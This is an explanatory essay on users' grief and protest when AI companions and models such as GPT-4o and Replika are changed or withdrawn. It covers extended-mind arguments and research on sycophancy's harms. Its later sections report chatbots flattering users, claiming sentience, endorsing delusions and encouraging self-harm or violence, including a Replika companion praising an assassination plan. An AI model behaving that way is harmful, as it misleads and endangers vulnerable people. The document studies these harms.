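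Lai also asked whether being forced to switch turned users' private disappointment into protest. Lai searched each post for phrases about lost choice, from mild to coercive, and for two kinds of protest, one about rights and the other about grief and betrayal. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned lost choice in any form and in 14.9% of posts that did not. It appeared in 51.6% of posts with the strongest wording about lost choice, such as "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief and betrayal was not clearly more common in posts that mentioned lost choice.

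This is thin evidence that coercion caused the protest. Only 31 posts used the strongest wording, so 51.6% means 16 posts, and all 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. The two measures also overlap, because the study counted talk of choice and consent as rights language, and a complaint about having no choice is already close to a claim about rights. Lai treats the results as associations and calls the threshold suggestive. The results are compatible with the idea that a gentler switch would have eased the argument about rights more than the grief.

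Attachment seems to vary considerably between groups of users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compares 74 Japanese and 76 English public posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, almost all from X. Naito counted a post as attachment if it described the model as something like a person, such as a trusted partner or the only friend who understood the writer. Attachment was the main theme of 58 of the Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the English ones (38%). English speakers were more likely to criticise OpenAI's governance, post insults or make jokes.

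Naito attributes the difference to culture, on the theory that Japanese people tend to define themselves through relationships and Westerners through independence. The study did not measure how anyone defined themselves, so this is a guess. Some of the gap may come from how the posts were coded. Naito put 24 of the English posts, many of them memes and in-jokes, in a miscellaneous category, compared with 10 of the Japanese posts. Without those posts, the gap is smaller but still large, with attachment accounting for 91% of the Japanese posts and 56% of the English.

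The reliability figure is also doubtful. Naito and a language model, GPT-5-Thinking, coded the posts independently, and Naito settled the disagreements. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa discounts the matches that two coders would reach by chance, so it has to be lower than the plain percentage of matches. But the coders disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, so the plain percentage was itself 82%. If they spread the posts across the categories roughly as the final coding does, kappa would be about 0.7. That is still respectable agreement, and the correction is too small to threaten the main comparison.

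Lai searched for a protest hashtag, Naito searched for mentions of GPT-4o in the first 48 hours, and they defined attachment differently, so these studies should not be merged into one estimate of how many GPT-4o users loved the model. Wu looked at the reasons people gave for keeping the model and found trust or a continuing relationship in 37% of the posts that offered any reason. The studies suggest that attachment was common among those who spoke up, as were practical and principled objections. They do not show what happened to anyone after the model was gone, and the best evidence on that comes from an earlier case.

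### Replika in 2023

Replika's maker, Luka, markets the app as "the AI companion who cares". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with their companion. Until February 2023, paying subscribers could also do erotic roleplay with it.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It cited reports that the app let minors reach sexually inappropriate content, and gave the company 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Replika strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic roleplay for all users worldwide. It did not tell users about the removal, and companions that had flirted back the day before now bluntly changed the subject.

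Users did not know why their Replika companions had changed or how long the change would last. Some wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companions, including erotic roleplay. People who signed up later did not get that option.

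The change was at least partly for safety, although a regulator forced Luka to act. It was poorly matched to the harm, because the regulator was worried about children and Luka removed the feature for adults around the world. Luka later gave erotic roleplay back to its longest-standing customers, which it would hardly have done if it thought the feature dangerous for adults. The worldwide removal therefore looks more like haste or legal caution than a judgement about adults' welfare. Luka gave adults no notice, explanation or choice, and safety did not require this. It could have run the age checks, told adults what was happening and kept their companions as they were.

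*AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, a 2025 legal commentary, accepts the changes Replika made in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence. But it adds that users have also lost their companions' established personalities to frequent updates, without explanation.

### How close users were, and what they expected to feel

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies on users of Replika and similar apps (preprint, latest version May 2025). Two of the studies measured how much these users had to lose.

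The researchers asked 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit to rate eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close relative, a favourite app and their Replika. The questions covered how far they could count on the other party, how satisfied they were with the relationship and how close it was. Replika scored higher than everything except the close relative. According to the paper's summary, users felt closer to Replika than to their best human friend, but the survey asked about a close friend. People who spend time on Replika forums are an unusual group, and those who answered felt about as close to their colleagues as to the apps and brands they used.

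Another survey asked 120 users to imagine that Replika, a pet, a car and four other things had each ceased to exist. Replika's chief executive helped the researchers post it on the company's official forums. On a 100-point scale, users expected to mourn Replika at 64, a favourite brand at 47 and a pet at 75, the only score higher than Replika's. But they expected losing Replika to disappoint them no more than losing a favourite app or their car. This difference supports the researchers' view that users meant something more by "mourning" than strong annoyance. However, the users were predicting how they would feel, and people who had lost a companion might have answered differently.

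### Before and after the Replika update

The study that most directly examines actual loss used 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023. The researchers compared posts from before 3 February with later ones, using software that labels a text as positive, negative or neutral and identifies its main emotion.

After the update, negative posts on the forums rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from about 24 to 60. The negative share of all posts rose from about 25% to 38%. Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). Posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. Replika's customers had paid for the feature that Luka removed, which may be why so many more of them thought of money than users in the Keep4o campaign did.

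The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. They found no comparable rise in negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Only 65 expressed sadness explicitly, so the software overcounted, but 60 of the 100 linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika and 40 linked it to losing the Replika altogether. In a similar check of 100 posts about serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's own struggles, and 32 of those attributed the struggles to the changes.

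The events of early February almost certainly caused the mood of these forums to collapse, but it is less clear which event was responsible. The Italian order, the loss of the feature, the company's silence and the companions' sudden coldness came at nearly the same time, so a study of dates cannot separate their effects. The removal might have hurt much less if Luka had announced it a month earlier with an explanation. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this study cannot establish causation by itself.

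Posts on Reddit also cannot show how many people the change harmed, or how badly:

- The forums had four times as many posts a day after the update, so a different mixture of people was probably writing. Angry users came to complain, and contented ones had no reason to. The share of negative posts can rise sharply without any particular person's mood getting worse.
- The 3,784 people who posted were about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users whom the paper credits to Replika. Nobody knows how the rest felt.
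- A post is not a diagnosis. Somebody who writes "I want to die" may be in danger or may be exaggerating, and a count of phrases treats the two alike.

The data also stop at the end of February. The paper reports that negative posts stayed above their earlier level for nearly a month, which was as long as the researchers looked. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a 2025 review of research on relationships with chatbots, repeats that the effect lasted nearly a month. The data do not show when the distress ended, or whether Luka's restoration of the old companions in late March relieved it.

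The same review describes a survey, from the same series of studies, of people who used Replika shortly after the update. Those who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. The survey gives more direct evidence about individuals than the forum posts do, but it doesn't show whether the perceived change or the poor mental health came first. People who were already low may have been more likely to feel that their companion had changed.

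### Two experiments, and the option to go back

To test cause directly, De Freitas and colleagues gave AI companion users different imaginary updates at random. In one experiment, 320 people imagined either that their companion was the same as before or that it had turned cold and was rejecting their company. Half of each group also read that the company would let users return to the original. These are the average scores for mourning, out of 100:

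| | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

Because participants were randomly assigned to read one version or the other, the difference between 8 and 51 must come from the imagined coldness. The option to go back reduced mourning by about 12 points, but people who had it still scored far higher than those whose companion had not changed. The researchers conclude that companies should avoid such changes in the first place. The option also made people slightly sadder when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made them suspect that something had.

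Participants in the experiment read a few sentences about an imaginary update rather than living through one, which limits what the results show about real losses. They were also probably less invested than the people who filled Replika's forums in 2023, since most thought of their companion as a friend and had no subscription, so the real effect could be larger than the measured one. The paper refers to harm to mental health, but the experiment measured how much people expected to mourn, how far they would think less of the app, and whether the companion still seemed the same.

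The last experiment tested whether an improvement could also feel like a loss. The researchers told some of the 302 participants that their companion now understood language much better, and others that it could talk to thousands of people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. A third group's companion stayed the same. People rated both updates as technical improvements, but mourning averaged 40 in the group whose companion loved others, 21 in the group whose companion understood language better, and 14 in the group whose companion had not changed.

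Even the better listener seemed to many people like a somewhat different companion. They rated its change in identity at 46 on a 100-point scale, compared with 18 for no change and 57 for the companion with 600 lovers. But they mourned little. People minded changes that made the relationship worse, and many seem able to accept a different companion if it treats them at least as well. This is encouraging for providers, since a safety change that leaves a companion warm may harm users much less than one that makes it cold. Consistent with this, people in a separate experiment in the paper's appendix thought that coldness or the loss of erotic roleplay changed a companion's identity more than the loss of its facial expressions did.

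Letting users go back is a good remedy only if the old behaviour is safe for those who choose it. That was plausible for Replika, because the Italian authority was concerned about minors, and age checks could address that. But if a model was changed because it flattered people into bad decisions, an option to restore it would return it to the users who enjoy the flattery.

### Later evidence, and losses with a warning

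An expanded version of the paper, *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026). According to Ru, it now covers 54,861 posts, seven surveys with 1,452 participants, and the launch of GPT-5 as well as the Replika update. After both events, users expressed more negative feeling, wrote more about loss and more often wanted the earlier version restored. The addition matters because the pattern was similar even though GPT-5 replaced a general assistant, not a product sold as a partner.

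In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 disruptions to AI companions on several platforms and compared the language of Reddit communities before and after them. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions. Several of these increases, including the one in suicidal expression, were larger when the provider had removed or restricted the features people used to keep up the relationship. Poor support during the transition was also associated with some worse reactions. The study has the usual limits of research based on forum posts, and it measures how communities wrote, not how many individuals became unwell. But its 30 events make it much less likely that the Replika findings were peculiar to one app or one month.

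It is harder to say whether a warning softens the loss. The companion app Soulmate told its users in advance that it would shut down, which gave them a chance to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a researcher, spoke to users as their companions went offline. Scientific American reported that many of them still expressed deep grief, though they knew the chatbot was not a real person. They told Banks that their feelings about the connection were real even if the connection was not.

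Notice may still be worth having. In Lai's sample, a person who had lost a chatbot they called Hugh wished for "a chance to say goodbye", which the Soulmate users had. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) argue in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that users get no closure when a model update, a safety intervention or a shutdown ends such a relationship, and that no platform has deliberately designed for endings. They expect more endings as laws require protection for vulnerable users. But none of these studies compared people who lost a companion with notice and an explanation to people who lost the same companion without either. The only remedy any of them tested by experiment was the option to go back, which a provider acting for safety will often be unable to offer.

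## Whether changing a person's AI injures the person

People can mourn a cancelled television series, but the broadcaster does not owe them another season. Users' distress after a change to a chatbot likewise shows that they lost something they valued, but not that anyone wronged them. They would have a much stronger claim to keep the chatbot unchanged if it had become part of them, because a company may not alter part of a person as freely as it alters its product. Some philosophers think a device can become part of a person's mind, and two of them have argued that damaging such a device may amount to assault.

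### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body, a view known as the extended mind thesis. Their main example compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes there too.

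Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because his entry, like her stored memory, is available when needed and guides action. Some might object that the notebook could be stolen, but they reply that a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain.

They did not think that every reference book is part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make the case a clear one:

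- **Constant use.** When the notebook might help, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He trusts what he reads there without checking it.
- **Past endorsement.** The information is in the notebook because he consciously accepted it at some earlier time.

Clark and Chalmers said it was arguable whether past endorsement is required, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also allowed that another person can serve the same purpose as the notebook if there is enough trust, reliance and accessibility. One of their examples is the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife's good memory for them.

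The thesis is still a minority view. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite assumption, that the mind lies within the body or brain, as arguably the most common even among philosophers of mind. Clark and Chalmers suggested near the end of their paper that, if the thesis is true, interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

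### The argument for extended assault

Carter and Palermos (2016), in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?*, developed a similar thought into an argument. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Some devices are part of a person's mind, provided that the person's thinking is closely enough integrated with them.
2. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault.
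3. Therefore, intentionally harming such a device is personal assault.

Carter and Palermos asked what would follow if minds extend into devices, without trying to prove that they do. For the claim about assault, they drew on a British legal definition of bodily injury, which covers injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". Its drafters were surely thinking of brains and nerves, but Carter and Palermos argued that assault matters because it damages a person's powers, whatever those powers are made of.

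One of Carter and Palermos's cases is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born able to see only in monochrome and has a device fixed to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012 police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off his head. Suppose the officers had damaged the device so that he heard the wrong sound for each colour, but had not hurt his body. Scrambling a sighted person's colour vision would plainly be an attack on the person, and Carter and Palermos see no good reason to treat Harbisson differently.

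In a case closer to that of a chatbot, a hacker's malware disables two laptops. One is brand new, and the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. If the argument is sound, only the second owner is the victim of an assault, because only his laptop had become part of how he thinks. The same reasoning would distinguish someone who opened a chatbot account yesterday from someone who has shaped one for two years.

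Carter and Palermos concluded that extended assault was "at least worthy of serious consideration", not that courts should recognise it.

### Whether a chatbot can be part of a mind

A chatbot can be in constant use and easy to reach, at least for people who have it on their phone and turn to it all day. Clark and Chalmers doubted that the internet would qualify for most people, except those unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, a philosophical paper on delusions that involve chatbots, imagines such a person, LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot with a memory feature to remind him of his favourite places in New York. He uses it regularly, it draws on their past conversations, and he trusts it. Osler thinks that integration comes in degrees and considers LLM-Otto highly integrated with his chatbot.

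Company control does not disqualify the chatbot, just as the possibility of tampering does not disqualify Inga's memory, but it does leave the user exposed. Osler points out that if the company put the memory feature behind a paywall, LLM-Otto might get a list of generic attractions when he asked for his favourites, and the chatbot would then be changing his memory instead of supporting it. Frequent changes also make a chatbot less like Otto's notebook, since a notebook that somebody else revised as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o would be a poor substitute for memory. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted in his notebook, but left the question open.

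If a user checks a chatbot's answers, the chatbot fails the condition of automatic endorsement, so it is not part of that user's mind in the way the notebook is part of Otto's. It does meet the condition for a user who accepts whatever it replies. But flattery can win that kind of trust, so the people with the best claim that the chatbot is part of them are also the people a sycophantic model can most easily mislead.

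Of the conditions for counting something as part of a person's mind, past endorsement is the one a chatbot meets least well. Otto's notebook contains only what he put there, but a chatbot writes new sentences that its user has never accepted. The user's saved notes and old conversations come closer, since many of them record what the user once told the chatbot. If past endorsement is necessary, the user's strongest claim is to keep those records, which a provider can usually preserve through a safety change. Without the condition, the new sentences could also count as part of the user's mind, but so could anything a provider's update leads the chatbot to write, including flattery.

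Carter and Palermos use a different test, which a chatbot passes more easily. They ask whether the person and the device continuously affect each other while the person is thinking. A shopping list fails because it guides the shopper without responding. A chatbot responds to each message, and its reply shapes what the person writes next. Safety changes usually alter how the chatbot responds, which on this test matters as much as its stored notes.

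This test may count too many things as part of a person's mind, an objection philosophers call cognitive bloat. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that Carter and Palermos's account is open to this objection in a way that earlier critics had overlooked. A phone call to a bank, like a conversation with a chatbot, is a continuous two-way exchange, but hardly anyone would say that the clerk had become part of the caller's mind. Carter and Palermos could answer that a single call is too brief, but they would then need to specify how long and how close an exchange has to be.

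Even a generous version of the thesis leaves out much of what users complained about. It explains why losing a planner or a memory aid might be an injury, but a person who mourns a companion is usually mourning another person, or something that felt like one. A widower whose wife remembered names for him has lost part of his memory, on Clark and Chalmers's view, but that is probably not what he grieves for most. Lai found more attachment than practical dependence among GPT-4o's defenders, so the strongest philosophical argument for continuity applies best to the smaller group, those who depended on the model practically. Some people belong to both groups, since a chatbot can be a tool and a conversation partner at once, as Osler emphasises.

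### Injury, or treatment without consent

Even if a chatbot is part of someone's mind, changing it may not harm them. Carter and Palermos argue from a premise about intentional harm to a conclusion about devices that someone has intentionally "compromised", but an update can alter a device without compromising it. If a provider made a planner more accurate, it would, on this assumption, change the user's mind for the better. A safety change injures the user only if it leaves them less able to do something they could do before, or worse off in some other way.

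Some safety changes do have this effect, and then the provider's intentions matter. The wrongdoers in Carter and Palermos's examples are a hacker who plants malicious software and police officers who grab at a device. A provider that trains a model to flatter less is trying to remove a fault. It may foresee that some users will lose a way of working, but not want that to happen. This is a real difference, but it does not excuse everything. A well-meaning surgeon who operates on a competent adult after the patient has refused still wrongs the patient by acting without consent, even if the operation succeeds.

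The closest comparison for a safety change to an integrated chatbot is therefore medical treatment without consent. Tesink and colleagues examine a related idea, the right to mental integrity, which Article 3 of the European Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises alongside physical integrity. Accounts of the moral right differ, but they broadly agree that it protects people from interference with their minds without their consent. Much of the discussion concerns criminal justice and forensic psychiatry, where the authorities may impose measures meant to change how a person thinks. Tesink and colleagues argue that if minds extend into devices, the right covers much more than the brain and may protect some of the devices themselves.

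One definition they cite describes interference as altering a person's desires by means "other than engaging with that person's autonomous thought". By that standard, how a provider makes a change matters as well as what it changes. A silent update bypasses the user's judgement, while a notice that explains the reason lets the user think about the change, dispute it and prepare for it, even if they cannot refuse it. Luka's silence about the 2023 Replika update would then have been a wrong in addition to any harm the update did.

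Medicine also has accepted exceptions to consent. Doctors may generally treat an unconscious patient in an emergency, and in many countries they may also treat some people whose illness prevents them from deciding, subject to safeguards such as an assessment and a right of appeal. A provider could give similar reasons for changing its model if the model were helping to drive users towards suicide. But the provider has not examined any of these users, and usually no independent body reviews its decision. It also changes the model for everyone to protect the few at risk, much like a drug company that reformulates a medicine because some patients react badly to it. Patients who did well on the old formula lose out and can reasonably ask for a warning and an alternative, though few people would call the company's decision an assault.

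It also matters whether a provider changes a chatbot or withdraws it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant could hold some of a customer's beliefs about which meals they like. The waiter may still take another job, and the customer has no claim to keep him. Retiring a model is somewhat similar, although a company that sold people the arrangement may owe them more than a waiter does. Changing a model's replies under the same name is more like secretly rewriting the notebook that Otto, the man with Alzheimer's in Clark and Chalmers's paper, uses as his memory. If a chatbot can be part of a person's mind, an unannounced change could be the worse intrusion, even though retirement provokes louder protests.

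### Whether a replacement undoes the loss

Carter and Palermos argue that damaging a device can injure its user even though a device, unlike a part of the body, can be replaced. They point out that bionic limbs may one day work as well as natural ones. If being replaceable turned an injury into property damage, deliberately smashing someone's bionic leg would then be no worse than breaking their furniture. They add that the user's brain adapts to a device, so recovery may involve relearning as well as buying a new one, and they expect this relearning could one day be as long and distressing as physiotherapy.

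They concede that the argument is weaker for the laptops and phones of their time, because a person could restore a backup to a new machine within hours. They worry more about attacks on online accounts and backups, and think the companies holding them might have greater responsibilities to users than people had assumed. Chatbot users depend even more on the company, because they cannot back up the model.

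How much a successor restores depends on what the user has lost. The business owner in Lai's sample might be working normally with a new model after a few weeks. That recovery would reduce the injury, but it wouldn't show that there was none, just as a healed arm was still broken. A good successor may even leave a person better off, as De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with the better listener suggests, but it would not help the person who lost Rui.

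### What calling it assault would add

Ruiz Rivera accepts for the sake of argument that minds may extend into devices, and asks what calling damage to a device "assault" would then add. The label might follow merely from defining "person" to include the laptop, in which case we learn nothing new about how bad the damage is. Alternatively, the label could imply that the damage is worse than people thought. That would assume that the moral right against assault always gives stronger protection than the right against property damage, which Ruiz Rivera thinks is a mistake. A shove on a crowded train, for example, is a smaller wrong than burning the only copy of a novel that somebody spent ten years writing.

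This criticism is persuasive about morality. Users who want to show that a change wronged them do better to explain what they can no longer do, how long it took to recover, and whether the provider could have avoided it, because calling the change an "assault" does not make those losses larger.

The label might matter more in law, because subscribers do not own the model they use. If a vandal smashes a laptop, its owner can claim for property damage whether or not the laptop was part of the owner's mind. Treating the loss of GPT-4o as an injury to the person could give a ChatGPT subscriber a claim beyond their contract. But Ruiz Rivera also argues that the extended mind framework cannot reliably ground legal protections. Chatbots support this argument, since a court would have to decide how much a user relied on the chatbot and how uncritically they trusted it. The answers would vary by subscriber,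 and users would strengthen their claims by showing that they never checked its replies.

In *Cyborg Rights*, Palermos (2025) goes further than the 2016 article and proposes that extended minds have rights to mental privacy, mental integrity and freedom from assault. He counts a technology as part of the mind only if it interacts with the person in both directions and its information updates along with the person's memories, beliefs and desires. He thinks smartphones already show such features, for example when a reminder appears because the phone's owner has reached a certain place. A chatbot that revises its notes about a user as they talk seems to qualify too.

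The right to mental integrity is the one most relevant to updates. Palermos fears that somebody could delete or rewrite the digital part of a mind while bypassing the person's defences. A provider that erased a user's saved memories without warning would come close to this, while making the replies less warm would be a less clear case. He does not claim that the rights always take priority, and he leaves for public debate whether security might override privacy and whether companies should make unauthorised access impossible under all circumstances. If protection that strict also shut out the provider, the provider could no longer correct a chatbot that had begun to mislead its owner.

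Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights*, objects that thoughts and stored data differ in kind. Reading someone's mind seems far worse than reading their phone, and Capriati suggests this is partly because thoughts never fit perfectly into language, whereas data on a device are already words, images or sounds that anyone can copy. Palermos writes that "if artefacts extend minds, they also extend persons", and Capriati asks whether we are ready to attach the same legal consequences to tampering with a device as to manipulating a mind through torture.

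This objection is stronger against a right to privacy than against a claim to continuity. Capriati imagines a climber caught on a mountain after dark, who might well rather lose the memory of the path than the phone that recorded it. For Capriati, the example shows only that data can be more useful than thoughts, and usefulness is not what makes thoughts special. But usefulness is a large part of what people lose when a provider changes a tool they depend on, and a climber whose phone goes dead is in trouble whether or not the phone was part of the climber's mind.

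### A planner that confirms a delusion

Suppose a man has used the same chatbot for two years to plan his days. It keeps track of his appointments and tablets, and each morning he follows the list it gives him. He also uses it to check his beliefs, such as whether a colleague's email was really rude. Two months ago he began to suspect that his neighbours were using their porch light to send each other signals about him. At first the chatbot treated this as one possibility among several. Now it agrees with him and logs each time the light goes on.

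The provider then updates the model so that it stops confirming such beliefs. The new version declines to continue the log and suggests that he talk to his doctor. It also happens to lay out his mornings in a format he finds hard to follow, and he misses two appointments in the first fortnight.

On the ordinary view, the company has swapped a dangerous tool for a safer and clumsier one. On the extended view, the update has injured one part of his mind and treated another. The chatbot was part of how he planned, so he now plans less well, much as if he had lost some of his memory. It was also part of his delusion. Osler argues that a delusion can grow out of the exchange between a person and an AI, without either simply passing it to the other. The update stops the chatbot from agreeing with him, which removes part of what kept the delusion going.

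The change may fall well short of a cure. Delusions persist despite contrary evidence, so the man may decide that the neighbours have tampered with the chatbot too, or he may move to a service that agrees with him. He may also be lonelier. Osler notes that people with psychosis can feel cut off from the world others share, and that a conversation partner who seems to share theirs comforts them.

Osler's main real case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he told his Replika companion, Sarai, that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. It also called his plan wise. He was psychotic, according to an assessment after his arrest. People with delusions often do not act on them, and Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement may have helped turn Chail's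 beliefs into action.

If Sarai was part of how Chail thought, the harm was happening within his mind, and an unchanged Replika would have continued it. The extended view therefore supports intervention as much as continuity. It also means that a provider can't simply leave the user's mind alone. If a safety update interferes with the minds of people who depend on a chatbot, so did the earlier training that made it agreeable. OpenAI's April 2025 update would have been one such interference and the rollback another. A defender of continuity can reply that providers make safety changes on purpose, whereas nobody intended to make users deluded. That may affect whether the word "assault" fits, but the lack of intent doesn't make the man with the porch light any better off.

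Asking his permission would not solve the problem either. He would probably refuse, because he believes in the signals, and he might well ask the chatbot whether to agree. The chatbot has damaged the judgment he would use to consent. Overriding his refusal would be paternalistic, but easier to defend than in most cases.

The hard case is a second user who relies on the same chatbot in the same way but has no delusions for the update to treat. She misses two appointments as well. If the extended mind thesis is true, the provider has injured her to help him, and it needs a better justification than it would for changing an ordinary product. It should look for a narrower change, warn her if the danger to others allows it, and help her recover. But the truth of the thesis would not settle whether the danger to people like him is great enough to justify her loss.

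### Whether safeguards destroy useful partnerships

The second user may have lost more than a convenient format. In *Guard Rails and Distributed Relational Cognition*, a paper on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, Jamhour argues that a person and an AI who work together for a long time can form a joint thinking system with abilities that neither has alone. In Jamhour's view, safeguards may prevent such partnerships from forming, because the conditions they restrict to prevent unhealthy attachment also make deep collaboration possible. Jamhour calls this the Guard Rails Paradox.

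Jamhour identifies four such conditions: continuity between sessions, freedom to explore uncertain ideas, a chance for the partners to adapt to each other's style, and the ability to discuss how the collaboration is going. Limiting memory weakens continuity, and requiring the model to always sound neutral and professional makes it harder for the partners to adapt to each other. Companies may overlook these losses because a research partnership that never develops goes unnoticed, unlike a suicide, which leads to headlines and lawsuits.

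Jamhour acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It consists of forum complaints, some journalism, and Jamhour's own months of work with Claude and ChatGPT. In the central episode, Jamhour asked a fresh instance of Claude how safety updates had affected their joint work, and it replied that the earlier conditions had allowed more open exploration. But the instance had no memory of the earlier sessions, so it could not compare them with later ones. Jamhour concedes that the answer may have been flattery, and claims only to have shown that such partnerships are possible.

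Osler's account of delusions answers Jamhour, though it was not written as a reply. The features that make a chatbot a good partner, such as familiarity with the user, a shared history and a readiness to build on the user's ideas, also let Chail's beliefs grow. A person and a chatbot can form a joint thinking system and still think badly. Osler mentions that chatbots may ease loneliness and shame, and does not conclude that people should avoid them. But the closeness of a partnership is not evidence that it is good for the person.

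Jamhour would deal with this by sorting users into tiers. The general public, which includes children and vulnerable people, would have strong safeguards, possibly stronger than today's. Researchers and professionals could have longer memory and a more flexible tone if they gave informed consent and passed a short check that they understood the risks. This would help the second user, who could show that she knew what she was agreeing to. But the check may not keep out the people it needs to. Osler mentions Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness when he began discussing with ChatGPT whether the world is a simulation. He came to believe that he was trapped in an illusion, yet he might easily have passed a test on the limits of chatbots. Jamhour also proposes regularly reviewing conversations in the higher tiers for patterns of flattery and undue influence. Reviewers would have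 had a better chance of noticing what was happening to Torres, but only by reading the kind of private exchange that Palermos wants the law to protect.

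## What harm the unchanged model does

A provider cannot judge a model that millions of people use by Eugene Torres's delusion alone. It needs to know how often such cases occur and whether a different model would have served those people better. The safety case for changing GPT-4o was that it flattered people and led some of them to rely on it, that this hurt them, and that newer models do less harm. Researchers have good evidence of the flattery and some evidence that it does modest harm to ordinary users. They know much less about whether anyone was better off after OpenAI changed the model.

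### How a pleasing chatbot can do harm

Friends usually express some doubt when someone tells them a strange idea. A chatbot that agrees with the idea removes this check, and the person can talk to it at any hour for as long as they like.

A model that follows the user's lead can also miss a crisis. If a man who has lost his job mentions in passing that his family would manage without him, a chatbot that keeps sympathising about the job may overlook the remark.

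Withdrawal from other people happens more slowly. Someone who gets instant understanding from a chatbot may begin to find friends hard work and see less of them. This can make the other harms worse, because fewer people are around to question the person's ideas or notice the danger they are in.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs contained 391,562 messages. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers could not identify the model that nine of the people had used.

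The researchers had a language model label every message and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient.

Two of the researchers read every message that the language model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%, or about seven. The chatbots did worse with the 82 messages about hurting other people, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper says in most places that they encouraged it in a third of cases, but in another place it gives 17%. One user thought that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend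 and threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then take revenge.

These logs show that GPT-4o could behave very badly over a long conversation, but not how often it did. Moore and colleagues recruited people because something had gone wrong, some of them through a support group, and excluded logs with no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of ordinary users. GPT-4o may dominate the logs only because it was ChatGPT's default model for so long. GPT-5, which accounted for 11.8% of the chats, also flattered users and endorsed delusions, but the researchers had too little data to say whether it was any better.

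Many of the 19 feared losing their chatbot. Some performed elaborate rituals to carry its personality from one session to the next, and Moore and colleagues thought that fears of the chatbot's erasure fuelled delusions about AI developers. Most people who want a model kept are not deluded, but for a few the wish for continuity was linked to their illness. Changing the model would protect them from its replies but might also seem to confirm their fears.

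### What flattery does to ordinary users

Most GPT-4o users never became deluded, so the case for changing it for everybody depends heavily on how it affected the rest. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, sided with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time on average.

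They then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their past over eight rounds with either a flattering or a less flattering chatbot. The flattering one approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterwards, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to return to it. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers reported that people rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% higher.

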